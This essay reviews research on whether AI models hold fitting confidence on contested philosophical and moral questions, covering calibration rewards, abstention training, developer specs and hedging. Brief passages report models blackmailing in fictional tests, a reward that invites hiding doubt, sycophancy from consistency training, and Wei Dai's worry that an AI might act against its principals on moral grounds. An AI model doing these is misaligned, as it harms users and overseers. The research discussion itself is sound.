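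$$\frac{(1-p)^2 + p^2}{2}$$

This is never below 0.25, so a model can do better than a coin flip only by telling the two conjectures apart. With only two, it could easily do that by luck. A useful test would need dozens of less famous problems, chosen from lists that mathematicians published before the problems were settled. It would also need to account for people's tendency to conjecture what they already believe. If 80% of the settled conjectures proved true, a model could look well calibrated just by giving each one a probability of 0.8.

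The design has two advantages over testing vintage models. It tests large models like the ones people use, and researchers could run it on the same model before and after reinforcement learning. If the later version gave probabilities further from 0.5 and had a worse Brier score, that would be direct evidence that the training had made it too decisive on questions that were open at the time.

The closest study is *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). It tested three models on 500 questions about scientific results and reported their calibration separately for results published before and after each model's cutoff. Without web search, all three scored higher on the earlier results in multiple-choice questions but slightly lower in yes-or-no questions, so it isn't clear how much their memory of those results helped.

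These tests don't stay fair for long. *Hindcast* (2026) points out that each new model is trained on more recent text, so a question whose answer was missing from this year's training data can have its answer included in next year's. Researchers could avoid this by asking today's models about problems that are still open, storing the answers, and scoring them when a proof appears. Some scores might take decades, but the results could not have been in the models' training data.

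### Which disputes get settled?

Good results on all of these tests would be only limited evidence about a model's confidence in philosophy, because settled disputes aren't a random sample of disputes. If 20 of 100 disputes have been settled and the model was right on 18 of those, it could be right on anywhere from 18 to 98 of the full 100. Researchers can narrow that range only by assuming that the unsettled disputes resemble the settled ones.

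In philosophy, settled disputes may not be representative of open ones, because people often stop counting a question as philosophy once it has a settled answer. In 1880 the German physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond listed seven "world riddles", including the apparent design in nature, the origin of sensation and the freedom of the will. Biologists now agree that natural selection explains the apparent design, and few people would call that a philosophical question today. Philosophers still debate sensation and free will, and their opinions barely moved between the surveys of 2009 and 2020. A backtest on du Bois-Reymond's list could therefore score a model on the apparent design in nature, but not on the riddles that most resemble the questions people now put to chatbots.

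The choice of questions can also bias the result. A researcher who picks old disputes from memory will tend to pick surprising ones, such as whether continents move, where most experts were wrong. A test made of these would make almost any informed model look overconfident, for much the same reason that Humanity's Last Exam did. A fairer test would use every question on a list drawn up at the time, such as du Bois-Reymond's, and report how many are still open.

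Some disputes end without either side winning. Physicists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries argued over whether light was a wave or a stream of particles, and quantum physics later described it as having features of both. The claim that light is a wave, as those physicists understood the word, has no obvious value of *y*. Leaving such cases out would remove the disputes in which a careful model should have doubted both answers.

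Still, a backtest would be better evidence about philosophy than a trivia quiz is. In 1930, anyone asking whether continents move had to weigh incomplete arguments from able people on both sides, much as someone does now with Newcomb's problem. If a model were 95% confident on many such questions but right on only 60% of them, that would show that it becomes too confident in response to persuasive arguments. It would probably have the same fault on questions about free will. A good result would be less informative, since the model might have relied on kinds of evidence that philosophy doesn't provide.

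### When the later consensus is a moral one

Moral disputes seem to allow a more direct test in philosophy, since some have ended in near-agreement. Slavery is the clearest example. If a model with a training cutoff of 1800 assigned a probability of 0.9 to the claim that slavery is permissible, its Brier score against today's consensus would be 0.81, close to the worst possible score of 1.

Most of us would say the model deserved that score because the arguments against slavery are good. The date of the consensus adds nothing to them. If most people in 2200 came to accept slavery again, the same model would score 0.01 against their view, and we wouldn't conclude that the model had been right all along. A later consensus is strong evidence of moral truth only if people reached it in a way that tends to lead to the truth, for instance by hearing from those they had ignored. If they reached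 it through conquest or changing economic interests, it is much weaker evidence.

The test has a clearer purpose on the expressivist reading, which treats moral confidence as a forecast of one's own later judgement. The views of later, better-informed people are then a guide to whether the forecast was good, but only a rough one, because those people may have forgotten some things as well as learned others.

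Old text also gives a poor picture of who disagreed. Enslaved people wrote few of the books that libraries kept, so a model might treat slavery as an open question because most of the writers it was trained on did. Underwood and colleagues warn that published writing reflects the experience of elites far more than other people's. The training text for all the vintage models in the table also ends long after the United States abolished slavery in 1865. Their cutoffs are better suited to other disputes, such as the one over votes for women in 1913.

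In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to turn moral change over centuries into a benchmark. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to make two models for each of nine centuries, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, as stand-ins for the people of that time. To compare the values of two models, they asked each one thousands of questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews, summarised its answers as a vector of 19 numbers, and measured how closely the two vectors pointed in the same direction.

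The benchmark has three tasks. In "Follow", an AI system has to keep up with human values as they change from century to century. In "Predict", it has to anticipate the values of later centuries. In "Coevolve", the system's output also changes the simulated people, and the system scores well if their values end up closer to those of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues tried two approaches. One retrained the system on the latest century's preferences at each step, and the other extended the trend of earlier centuries and trained the system on the values it projected. The table shows the best score for each approach. Higher is better, but scores for different tasks aren't comparable:

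| Task | Latest preferences | Projected trend |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 7.03 | 6.95 |
| Predict | 31.68 | 31.33 |
| Coevolve | 38.65 | 38.96 |

Projecting the trend barely helped, even on the task designed to reward it. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive, and say their century models reflect historical values only to a limited extent.

A more basic problem with using ProgressGym as a backtest is that its century models aren't vintage models. Qiu and colleagues made all of them by further training Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern web text, so the eighteenth-century model could have learned that slavery would end. The "Predict" task also rewards closeness to later values, regardless of how a system acquired them. A system that had twenty-first-century values from the start would get a top score without predicting anything.

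Qiu and colleagues did not assume that moral change has a particular direction, which keeps their own moral views out of the scoring. But the scoring still treats whatever came later as progress. It measures a system's agreement with later values, not its confidence, so it can't show whether the system was overconfident in the values of its time.

More recent work has drawn moral verdicts from a real vintage model, Talkie. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people guess whether an AI model would call morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Some guessed Talkie's verdicts and the others guessed GPT-5.5's. Those in the Talkie group became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. The experiment measured participants' opinions, not Talkie's calibration, but researchers could ask a vintage model for a credence in the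 same way as a verdict.

A moral backtest would be easier to justify if it scored the factual claims each side relied on. In 1913 some opponents of votes for women predicted that family life would suffer, while some supporters predicted that women's votes would end wars. Researchers could ask TypewriterLM for its credence in each prediction and compare its answers with what historians have since found. If it was 90% confident in predictions that mostly failed, any moral verdict that depended on them would be poorly supported. The backtest still could not score the claim that women had a right to vote whatever the consequences.

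## Can models be trained to express fitting uncertainty on open questions?

If a backtest showed that a model was 90% confident in claims that mostly turned out false, its developers could try to correct this with more training. But training requires a score for each response, and nobody can score an answer to a contested question as right or wrong. Developers could train the model to state confidence that matches its accuracy on questions that do have answers, and hope it does the same on contested ones. Or they could score something other than correctness, such as whether the model's answers are consistent.

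### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, start with the usual reward for correctness and subtract the squared error of the stated confidence. If *q* is the stated confidence, and *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. A wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01.

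Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then

$$p - \left[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\right] = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

As with the Brier score, a model gets the best average score by stating its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, it scores 0.36 on average by stating 60% and about 0.24 by stating 95%. A model that states its actual chance, *p*, scores *p*² on average. Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

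Some other rewards for calibration lack that second property. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.24 on average, but it could lose nothing by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the squared error with a logarithmic penalty creates the same problem, even if the reward still includes the point for a right answer. The honest model would then average 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or about −0.07, which is less than the zero it would get for a deliberate mistake.

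Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in two separate experiments. One used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. The researchers had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. The other used 15,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the models on the same kind of question and on five or six other question sets, all with answer keys:

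| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics, calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy on the kind of question used in training, and it roughly halved calibration error on other kinds. Prompting alone helped much less. When the researchers told the HotpotQA model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error on other datasets fell from 0.46 to 0.39.

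Some of the improvement on other sets may be a general drop in confidence, which would help any overconfident model. One check is to compare each model's Brier score with the score it would have got by stating the same confidence every time. The model trained with the calibration reward on HotpotQA scored 0.21 on other sets, better than the 0.25 from always stating 56%. The one trained on mathematics scored 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from always stating 51%, so what it learned about confidence from mathematics was of limited use even on factual questions.

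Suppose researchers extended this reward to Newcomb's problem by picking a random philosopher who had taken a side and treating that philosopher's answer as correct. The expected reward would be 0.56² = 0.31 for recommending both boxes with 56% confidence, and 0.44² = 0.19 for recommending B alone with 44% confidence. Training would therefore teach the model to always recommend the majority view and give the survey's figure as its confidence.

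### Learning when to abstain

Other researchers have trained models to recognise questions that can't be answered from the information given. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) first compared models with people. The 83 people whose results they analysed spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. As in Fan and colleagues' tests, reasoning models usually flagged the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but then kept going.

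Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore penalised reasoning that continues after that point. Let *a* be 1 for a correct response (which can be an abstention) and 0 otherwise, *n* the number of sentences of reasoning, and *k* the first sentence that mentions missing information, as identified by another model. The reward is

$$r = 0.5 + 0.5a - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Suppose a model notes the gap in its tenth sentence. It earns 0.92 if it stops after the twelfth sentence and abstains, 0.625 if it abstains after 40 sentences, and 0.125 if it guesses after 40.

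The researchers trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models then abstained on unanswerable questions more often, by an average of 14.7 or 17.5 percentage points (the researchers give both figures), while their accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points. Their reasoning was 44% shorter.

Shorter reasoning wasn't necessary for the improvement, however. A simpler reward, which counted only whether the response was correct, did more for abstention on questions from AbstentionBench. The table gives the results for the smaller models:

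| Reward | Abstained, subjective or false premise | Abstained, other unanswerable | Correct, answerable subjective or false premise | Correct, other answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46% | 69% | 64% | 72% |
| Correctness and efficiency | 61% | 77% | 66% | 72% |
| Correctness only | 73% | 85% | 56% | 69% |

The advantage of the efficiency term was that the models kept their accuracy on answerable questions. The subjective questions are the closest to contested ones, but these figures combine them with questions with false premises, and there were only about 85 of the two kinds in the test.

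The reward also creates an incentive to hide doubt. The penalty applies only if the model mentions missing information, so a wrong guess that doesn't mention it gets 0.5, while the model that noted the gap and then guessed after 40 sentences gets 0.125. Tsvilodub and colleagues found no sign that models learned to hide doubt, since they still noted the gap at about the same point or earlier. The risk could grow as models depend less on written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

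Stopping at the first doubt would be a bad habit in philosophy, because someone who notices that experts disagree about Newcomb's problem still has to weigh the arguments.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained models to abstain using a single question. It asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call that drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but omits the initial rate. They used two copies of the same model. One copy stayed fixed and had an instruction to answer if the information was sufficient and abstain if it wasn't. The other had no instruction and wrote 32 responses at each of ten training steps. At every token of those responses, training moved the second copy's probabilities towards those of the first by reducing

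$$D = \sum_v \pi(v)\,\ln\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{fixed}}(v)}$$

where π(*v*) is the probability that the copy in training gives to token *v*. Suppose that copy gives 80% to a word that begins an invented rate and 20% to one that begins an abstention, while the fixed copy gives them 30% and 70%. Then *D* is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. It falls to zero when the copies agree.

Li and Gu tested three sizes of Qwen3 on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science:

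| Model | Abstained correctly, before | With instruction, no training | After training | Answerable questions right, before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 64.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| 4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| 8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 85.9% | 92.1% | 89.1% |

The training seems to have changed how the models responded after noting a problem with a question. Before training, the 4B model noted a problem in nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. After training, that share fell to 4.5%. A probe of the model's internal activity distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training.

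Training improved abstention only when the example lacked necessary information, but the example didn't have to involve arithmetic. When Li and Gu restored the initial rate in the payphone question, training on it no longer improved abstention. When they instead trained the 4B model on a request to answer "a general question" that included no question, its correct abstentions still rose to 76.2%. They call the method unlabelled because training uses no answer or label, though they chose a question they knew was unanswerable.

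This method is promising for contested questions because it needs only an instruction that the model already partly follows. A developer could tell the fixed copy to give the best arguments on each side and an honest credence, then train the other copy to do so unprompted. But the 4B model abstained more often after training than the instructed copy it was imitating. Li and Gu could check that this was mostly an improvement, although the model also abstained on 3.2% of answerable questions. On philosophical questions, a model could become more noncommittal than its developer intended, and the developer would have no answer key to check it against.

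### Training for consistency

Developers can score a model's consistency without an answer key. *Position* proposes scoring sets of responses together, for example by giving a pair 0 if the two responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't. A developer could ask about Newcomb's problem once as a user who hopes to hear "take B alone" and once as a user who hopes to hear "take both", and penalise the model if its recommendation changes.

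The danger is that a model can become consistent without becoming more reasonable. Suppose it must choose a side, and it picks B alone with probability *s*, independently each time. The chance that two answers agree is

$$s^2 + (1-s)^2$$

This is 0.52 when *s* is 0.6, 0.82 when *s* is 0.9, and 1 when *s* is 1. Rewarding agreement therefore trains a model that leans slightly toward one answer to give that answer every time. If this happens on every question, the model becomes dogmatic about all of them.

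If "philosophers disagree" is also a permitted answer, the model can get a perfect score by always giving it, even when someone asks whether slavery was wrong. Scoring stated credences doesn't solve this problem. If a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, it can change them to 0.6 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, or 1 and 0, and a check that the two add up to 1 will score all three corrections the same.

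*Position* suggests training for consistency together with rewards for helpful and specific responses, or limiting how far the model may drift from its earlier behaviour. Adding checkable questions scored with Damani and colleagues' reward would also discourage blanket caution. A model with a 95% chance of being right would receive an average reward of 0.70 if it stated 50% confidence, compared with 0.90 if it stated 95%. But a model could still be noncommittal about philosophy without losing reward, as long as it was definite about trivia.

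The choice of paired prompts also affects the results of consistency training. *Position* cites an experiment in which this training made some specially constructed models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. If the paired prompts all express the same opinion, a model that agrees with the user will look consistent.

Calibration training can improve coherence as a side effect. When Damani and colleagues sampled competing answers to the same HotpotQA question, the calibrated model's confidence in them added up to about 1, although its training reward did not involve comparing answers. On unfamiliar question sets the totals were above 1, so the model was still overconfident in answers that couldn't all be right, though less so than the model trained only for correctness.

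### Asking people to judge the reasoning

People can often tell whether an answer about free will deals fairly with the main objections, even if they can't tell whether the answer is true. Their judgements could therefore serve as a training signal. But a rater who sees only one response can't tell real doubt from habitual hedging, so the model may learn only a humble tone.

Anthropic's work on a different problem suggests that the quality of the reasoning in training examples matters a lot. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional tests. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar situations, which reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with a preference model, which scores responses for use in training,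 worked even less well.

Training on examples with better ethical reasoning reduced the rate to about 3%. The researchers produced these examples by giving the model an extra instruction, which they removed before training. The most effective version told the model, among other things, to openly acknowledge its uncertainty about the right course of action. This helped prevent harmful actions, but it would be a risky way to teach calibration, because the model could learn to say it is uncertain whether or not it is.

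To reward fitting uncertainty, raters would need to see more of the model's behaviour. A developer could show them ten of the model's answers to the same question and its replies to one strong objection and one weak one. Raters could then reward a tentative tone only if the ten answers reached different conclusions or the strong objection changed the model's confidence. Raters' own opinions could still affect their judgments. For example, a rater who favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem may think that any argument for taking only box B is badly reasoned.

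### Does calibration carry over to contested questions?

Kutasov and colleagues got their most encouraging result by training Claude on examples in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, although in the tests Claude itself faced the dilemma and could act. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice reduced harmful actions to about 1%, which matched the effect of 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate audit of its behaviour, where training on the test-like examples had brought little benefit.

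The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without it, the rate of harmful actions was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models should learn why some actions are better than others, as well as see examples of good behaviour. A similar approach might help with calibration. Damani and colleagues found that first training their mathematics model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty lowered its calibration error on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but also lowered its accuracy on those subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

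But Kutasov and colleagues measured harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer, which almost everyone agrees an AI shouldn't do. A model could learn to avoid blackmail without learning how confident to be about free will. Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, is less optimistic about this kind of training. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two views are compatible, since training on Kutasov and colleagues' lookalike examples didn't generalize either.

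A finding by Yax and colleagues gives a more specific reason to doubt that calibration will carry over to open questions. Models they trained to predict their own accuracy learned to rely on how consistent their answers were, and this reliance carried over to new subjects. Many models nearly always choose box B alone in Newcomb's problem, so calibration training could make them more confident in that answer without giving them any better reason for it.

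A direct test would start with one open model and train three versions on the same checkable questions. The first would get a reward only for correct answers, and the second would get Damani and colleagues' reward. The third would learn to lower its stated confidence by a fixed amount on every question, to show what general modesty looks like. Researchers would then compare the second version with the first on three kinds of question outside the training subjects:

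| What the second version learned | Claims that informed people accept | Contested questions | Disputes settled after the model's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration that carries over | Confidence stays high | Confidence falls most where verdicts are unstable | Better Brier score, beyond what modesty gives |
| General modesty | Confidence falls | Confidence falls by a similar amount | About the same Brier score as the third version |
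| Calibration only in the training subjects | No change | No change | No change |

These predictions assume that the first version starts out overconfident. Only the recently settled disputes would measure calibration directly. On contested questions, the researchers could have two copies of each version argue opposite sides, then ask each copy how likely its own side is to be right and add the two credences. If the sum fell from 1.55 in the first version to 1.1 in the later one, while confidence that slavery was wrong stayed at 99%, a general drop in confidence would not explain the change well.

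Damani and colleagues have released their code and models, so researchers could try the first two versions now. A model with 7 billion parameters may know too little about Newcomb's problem for its credence to be informative, so they would need to repeat the training on a larger one. Varying the training subjects would also be worthwhile, because a model that learned calibration only from mathematics might fail where one trained on history, law and forecasting would succeed.

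## Should a model take a position on contested questions or hold back?

If calibration training gave a model a reasonable credence of 0.8 that eating meat is wrong, its developer would still have to decide whether the model should tell users that. Some people who ask about meat want an opinion they can argue with. Others would prefer that a company's chatbot not share opinions, especially when it talks to millions of people.

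### What developers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a long document on how their models should behave. Anthropic announced a new version of its document, a constitution for Claude, in January 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" that uses judgement in real decisions, including where there is moral uncertainty and disagreement. It also wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty.

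OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the guidance now rests on five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

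These two values can conflict when a user asks for the model's opinion, because an honest answer may do some of the user's thinking for them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on a similar conflict. OpenAI wants a model to point out consequences that a user has overlooked and to help the user reflect, but not to guess where that reflection will lead and act as if the user had already got there. This limit is important on the expressivist reading, which treats moral confidence as a forecast of later judgement. Even if a model were 80% sure that a user would come to oppose eating meat after enough thought, it would have to leave the thinking to the user.

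In February 2025, OpenAI gave more specific guidance on divisive topics, telling models under the heading "Seek the truth together" not to steer users with an agenda. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* gives the example of taxation, where a model should set out the pros and cons without a built-in stance. Mowshowitz considers the latest version of the Model Spec similar in philosophy and practice to the one before it, so OpenAI probably still wants models to follow this guidance.

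Anthropic takes a similar approach to politics. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the company was training Claude to treat competing viewpoints with equal depth, while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* argued that the real purpose was to bring Claude into line with political demands. On Anthropic's own test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. A high score doesn't show that a model is undecided, because a model that was 95% sure a tax cut would do harm could score as well as one that was 50% sure, if it kept its view out of its answers.

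Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' own rules and found significant gaps between what the developers promise and what the models do. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, which contested questions mostly are.

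### When a model has a view it should keep to itself

Calibration concerns how confident a model should be, not whether it should reveal its view, which is a matter of reticence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 in one side of the debate over eating meat, and its developer has told it not to take sides. If the model replied that it had no idea which side was right, it would be lying. It could truthfully reply that philosophers disagree, but many users would conclude that it was undecided. It would do better to say that it prefers not to give its own view, and then set out the arguments.

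OpenAI's rules about secrets support this last reply. Under the October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a model that has to keep its instructions confidential should decline to answer if a user asks whether they include a certain word, since "no" would be a lie and "yes" would reveal the secret. A model could keep its opinion on meat private in the same way, without pretending to be unsure.

The same document gives an example of when a model should express doubt. A user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. A good reply names the typical cause, a sudden drop in blood pressure, and mentions that there are other possible causes, while a bad reply states that the user has that condition. In another example, a user asks whether to buy shares in a particular company, and the approved reply declines to give direct advice but still says that broad index funds suit most people better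 than individual shares. So a model that holds back on one question can be definite about a closely related one. For example, it could decline to say whether eating meat is wrong and still state firmly that pigs feel pain.

Training can make it hard to tell whether a model is declining to answer or is unsure. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's training rewards answers the company considers neutral. If "thoughtful people disagree" gets the same reward whether the model's credence is 0.5 or 0.95, users can't tell from that phrase how confident the model is. Developers who want a model to hold back should therefore measure its credences separately, in tests where it is allowed to state them.

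Training might also change the credences themselves. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, points out that if there are objective moral facts, they could sometimes require an AI to act against the wishes of the people it serves. An AI that isn't sure whether such facts exist should therefore have some doubt about whether it should always do what people want. Dai worries that training against this doubt could make the AI firmly believe that there are no moral facts, or teach it to hide what it thinks. One reader suggested avoiding the conflict by having some systems do philosophy and others follow instructions.

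OpenAI's approach suggests another option. In March 2026, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. They should instead follow a "chain of command", which ranks whose instructions take priority, even when some people might disagree with the result. This rule governs conduct, so it needn't require any particular belief. A civil servant can carry out a policy while giving it only a 60% chance of being right, and perhaps a model could too. But it isn't clear that developers can train a model's conduct without also shifting its credences.

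### The case for more doubt

Dai argues more broadly that philosophy is harder than most philosophers admit. In Dai's view, they often propose solutions to old problems very confidently, even after failing to convince many of their colleagues, and they seldom seriously attack their own ideas. Outside ethics, they rarely argue that the right response to a question is to be confused about it. Dai suggests that universities don't reward modesty, and that people who see how hard philosophy is may choose another career.

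Overconfidence about ethics could be very costly if people or AI systems committed themselves to the wrong values. Suppose that committing to a moral theory now would bring a gain *G* if the theory is right and a loss *L* if it is wrong, compared with keeping other options open. For someone whose credence in the theory is *p*, committing is worthwhile only if

$$pG - (1-p)L > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

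If the possible loss is nine times the possible gain, the credence has to be above 90% to justify committing. If the evidence supported only 80% but a government's AI adviser stated 95%, the government would commit itself when it should have waited. Dai recommends building up generally useful resources and avoiding moral catastrophes until people understand ethics better. However, the formula leaves out the harm that waiting often does. A country that refused to abolish slavery until it was certain that slavery was wrong would have done great harm in the meantime.

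In June 2026, Dai discussed with Forethought, a research organisation, whether leading AI systems' competence in philosophy and strategy is bound to lag dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. An obvious reason to expect a lag is that a program can check a proof but not an answer about free will. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that answers in philosophy are generally unverifiable but is more hopeful that AI can do it well.

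Academic philosophers who replied to Dai thought the charge of overconfidence was unfair. One said that the confident tone of philosophy papers is mostly a convention and doesn't reflect how confident the writers are. Another said that philosophers often abandon projects as problems accumulate, but hardly anyone wants to publish or read a paper that only withdraws an earlier claim. Some do change their minds in public, and the influential philosopher Hilary Putnam was famous for it.

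Dai's evidence is thin, since by Dai's own account it comes from casual observation from outside universities. But even if the philosophers are right about themselves, their replies point to a problem for language models. Models learn from published papers, which contain little of the doubt that philosophers share with one another in private. If journals print the confident arguments and few of the retreats, the training text will make many positions look more secure than their own defenders think they are. A model could then learn the confident tone without learning that it is only a convention.

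Another critic doubts that more philosophy would make people less dogmatic, because intellectuals have often been the most fervent believers in detailed ideologies such as communism. This critic puts more trust in democracy, free speech, and rules that have held up well in many situations, such as "don't kill people". Dai answers that careful philosophical reasoning differs from most of what people have called philosophy, but grants that a little of it may do more harm than good. Dai blames poor reasoning for social Darwinism, and thinks better reasoning is why AI researchers now rarely propose to give an AI the one true morality.

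The critic objects that the argument relies heavily on the word "careful". Unless people can recognise careful reasoning in advance, the word may just mean philosophy that turned out well. The same problem arises with models. He and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning tended to entrench models' opinions on value-laden questions, so telling a model to think harder about ethics won't necessarily make it more modest.

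### What constant hedging costs

A model can also be too cautious to be useful. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers at American universities for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, and had those with little experience of language models try GPT-4 during the interview. Some saw limited uses for models, such as in teaching undergraduates, but none were convinced that models could reliably help with serious critical thinking. Philosophers called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly". One complaint was that models covered every side of a question, but in an uninteresting way.

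The models hedged, and several philosophers also found it easy to talk one into contradicting itself. When they pointed out a problem with an answer, the model would apologise and offer a correction that sounded convincing but didn't fix the problem. If a model is unsure because it has weighed the arguments, it should be able to explain what is unconvincing about each of them, but the models in these interviews didn't seem to have a considered position to defend.

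These interviews were about GPT-4, which is long out of date. Evidence from 2026 is thin and doesn't come from philosophers' own use of the models. In the May 2026 test of moral advice, models still usually hedged about which jobs were best. Claude sometimes gave up its Sleeping Beauty answer when the blogger showed it opposing arguments, which would be a fault only if those arguments were poor. The philosophers had also complained that models were incurious, and Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI's latest revision cut back its instruction to be curious.

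Ye and colleagues propose three roles for a model, only two of which require it to express views. The Interlocutor takes positions, asks its own questions and changes its mind when the user makes a reasonable point. The Respondent adopts a definite set of beliefs and reacts to the user's ideas from that standpoint. The Monitor expresses no view of its own, but it suggests approaches the user has missed and asks uncomfortable questions about method. A model that holds back on divisive topics could take this role and still make users think harder.

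Too much caution could also suppress moral views that are unusual but correct. A Forethought podcast discussed how selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to people could lock in something mediocre. In 1700, a chatbot that leaned against slavery would have seemed weird to many of its users, and a developer who trained it to report only the balance of opinion would have removed a correct moral view. The same training would also have removed many views that were weird and wrong, and the developer would have had no list of correct answers to tell them apart.

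### When one model's view reaches many people

A philosopher who defends vegetarianism in a seminar may influence 20 students, who will hear other views from other teachers. A popular model can pass on the same leaning to everyone who asks. Models from different companies often give similar answers, so a user who checks with a second chatbot may well get the same view.

How much a model's view sways users probably depends on how the model expresses it. One of the philosophers Ye and colleagues interviewed thought people tend to be drawn to confident, common-sense answers. If so, a confident answer should sway more users than a tentative one, even when the reasons are the same.

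A slight leaning in a widely used model's answers could matter even if it changed few users' minds. If it led one user in 100 to change sides, that would be 100,000 people out of 10 million users.

The effect would probably be larger if someone asked whether eating meat is wrong and the model argued at length for one answer. But a model can give its opinion without trying to persuade, for instance by including the best argument against that opinion.

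If a model changes people's minds and is right, they are better off. But it may be just as persuasive when it is wrong, and then everyone it persuades makes the same mistake. Their agreement would also be weak evidence for anyone else, since it would all come from one source.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose a user asks the model with a credence of 0.8 whether eating meat is wrong, and no developer has told it to hold back. It could answer in any of these styles:

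| Style | Answer |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Yes. It makes animals suffer badly for the sake of a minor pleasure. |
| Survey of views | Philosophers disagree. In a 2020 survey, about half thought eating meat was permissible, a quarter accepted only products such as milk, and most of the rest rejected those too. |
| Credence with reasons | Probably. I'm about 80% confident, mainly because of how much farm animals suffer. If their pain turned out to be much milder than it seems, I'd drop to about 50%. About half of philosophers think eating meat is permissible. |

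A verdict without a confidence level is quick to read and gives the user something definite to argue with. But the user can't tell whether the model is 80% or 99% sure, and that can affect what they should do. An 80% chance that eating meat is wrong may be enough reason to choose a dinner without meat, but not to end a friendship with someone who eats it.

Surveying the views on a contested question leaves the decision to the user but doesn't help them judge which arguments are good. The user might also see that half of philosophers accept eating meat and conclude that there is a 50% chance it is permissible. And a model that lists only some of the views, or describes one more sympathetically, can still pass on its leaning without stating it.

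The credence with reasons is the most useful answer for the user. Someone who thinks farm animals suffer less than the model assumes can see roughly how to adjust the figure. When discussing why brain processes come with experience, the philosopher David Chalmers once gave 10% to the view that consciousness is an illusion, 30% to the view that all matter has some form of it, 30% to the view that the mind isn't physical, and 30% to something else. If he had picked one of these views, his listeners wouldn't have known that he thought it was probably false.

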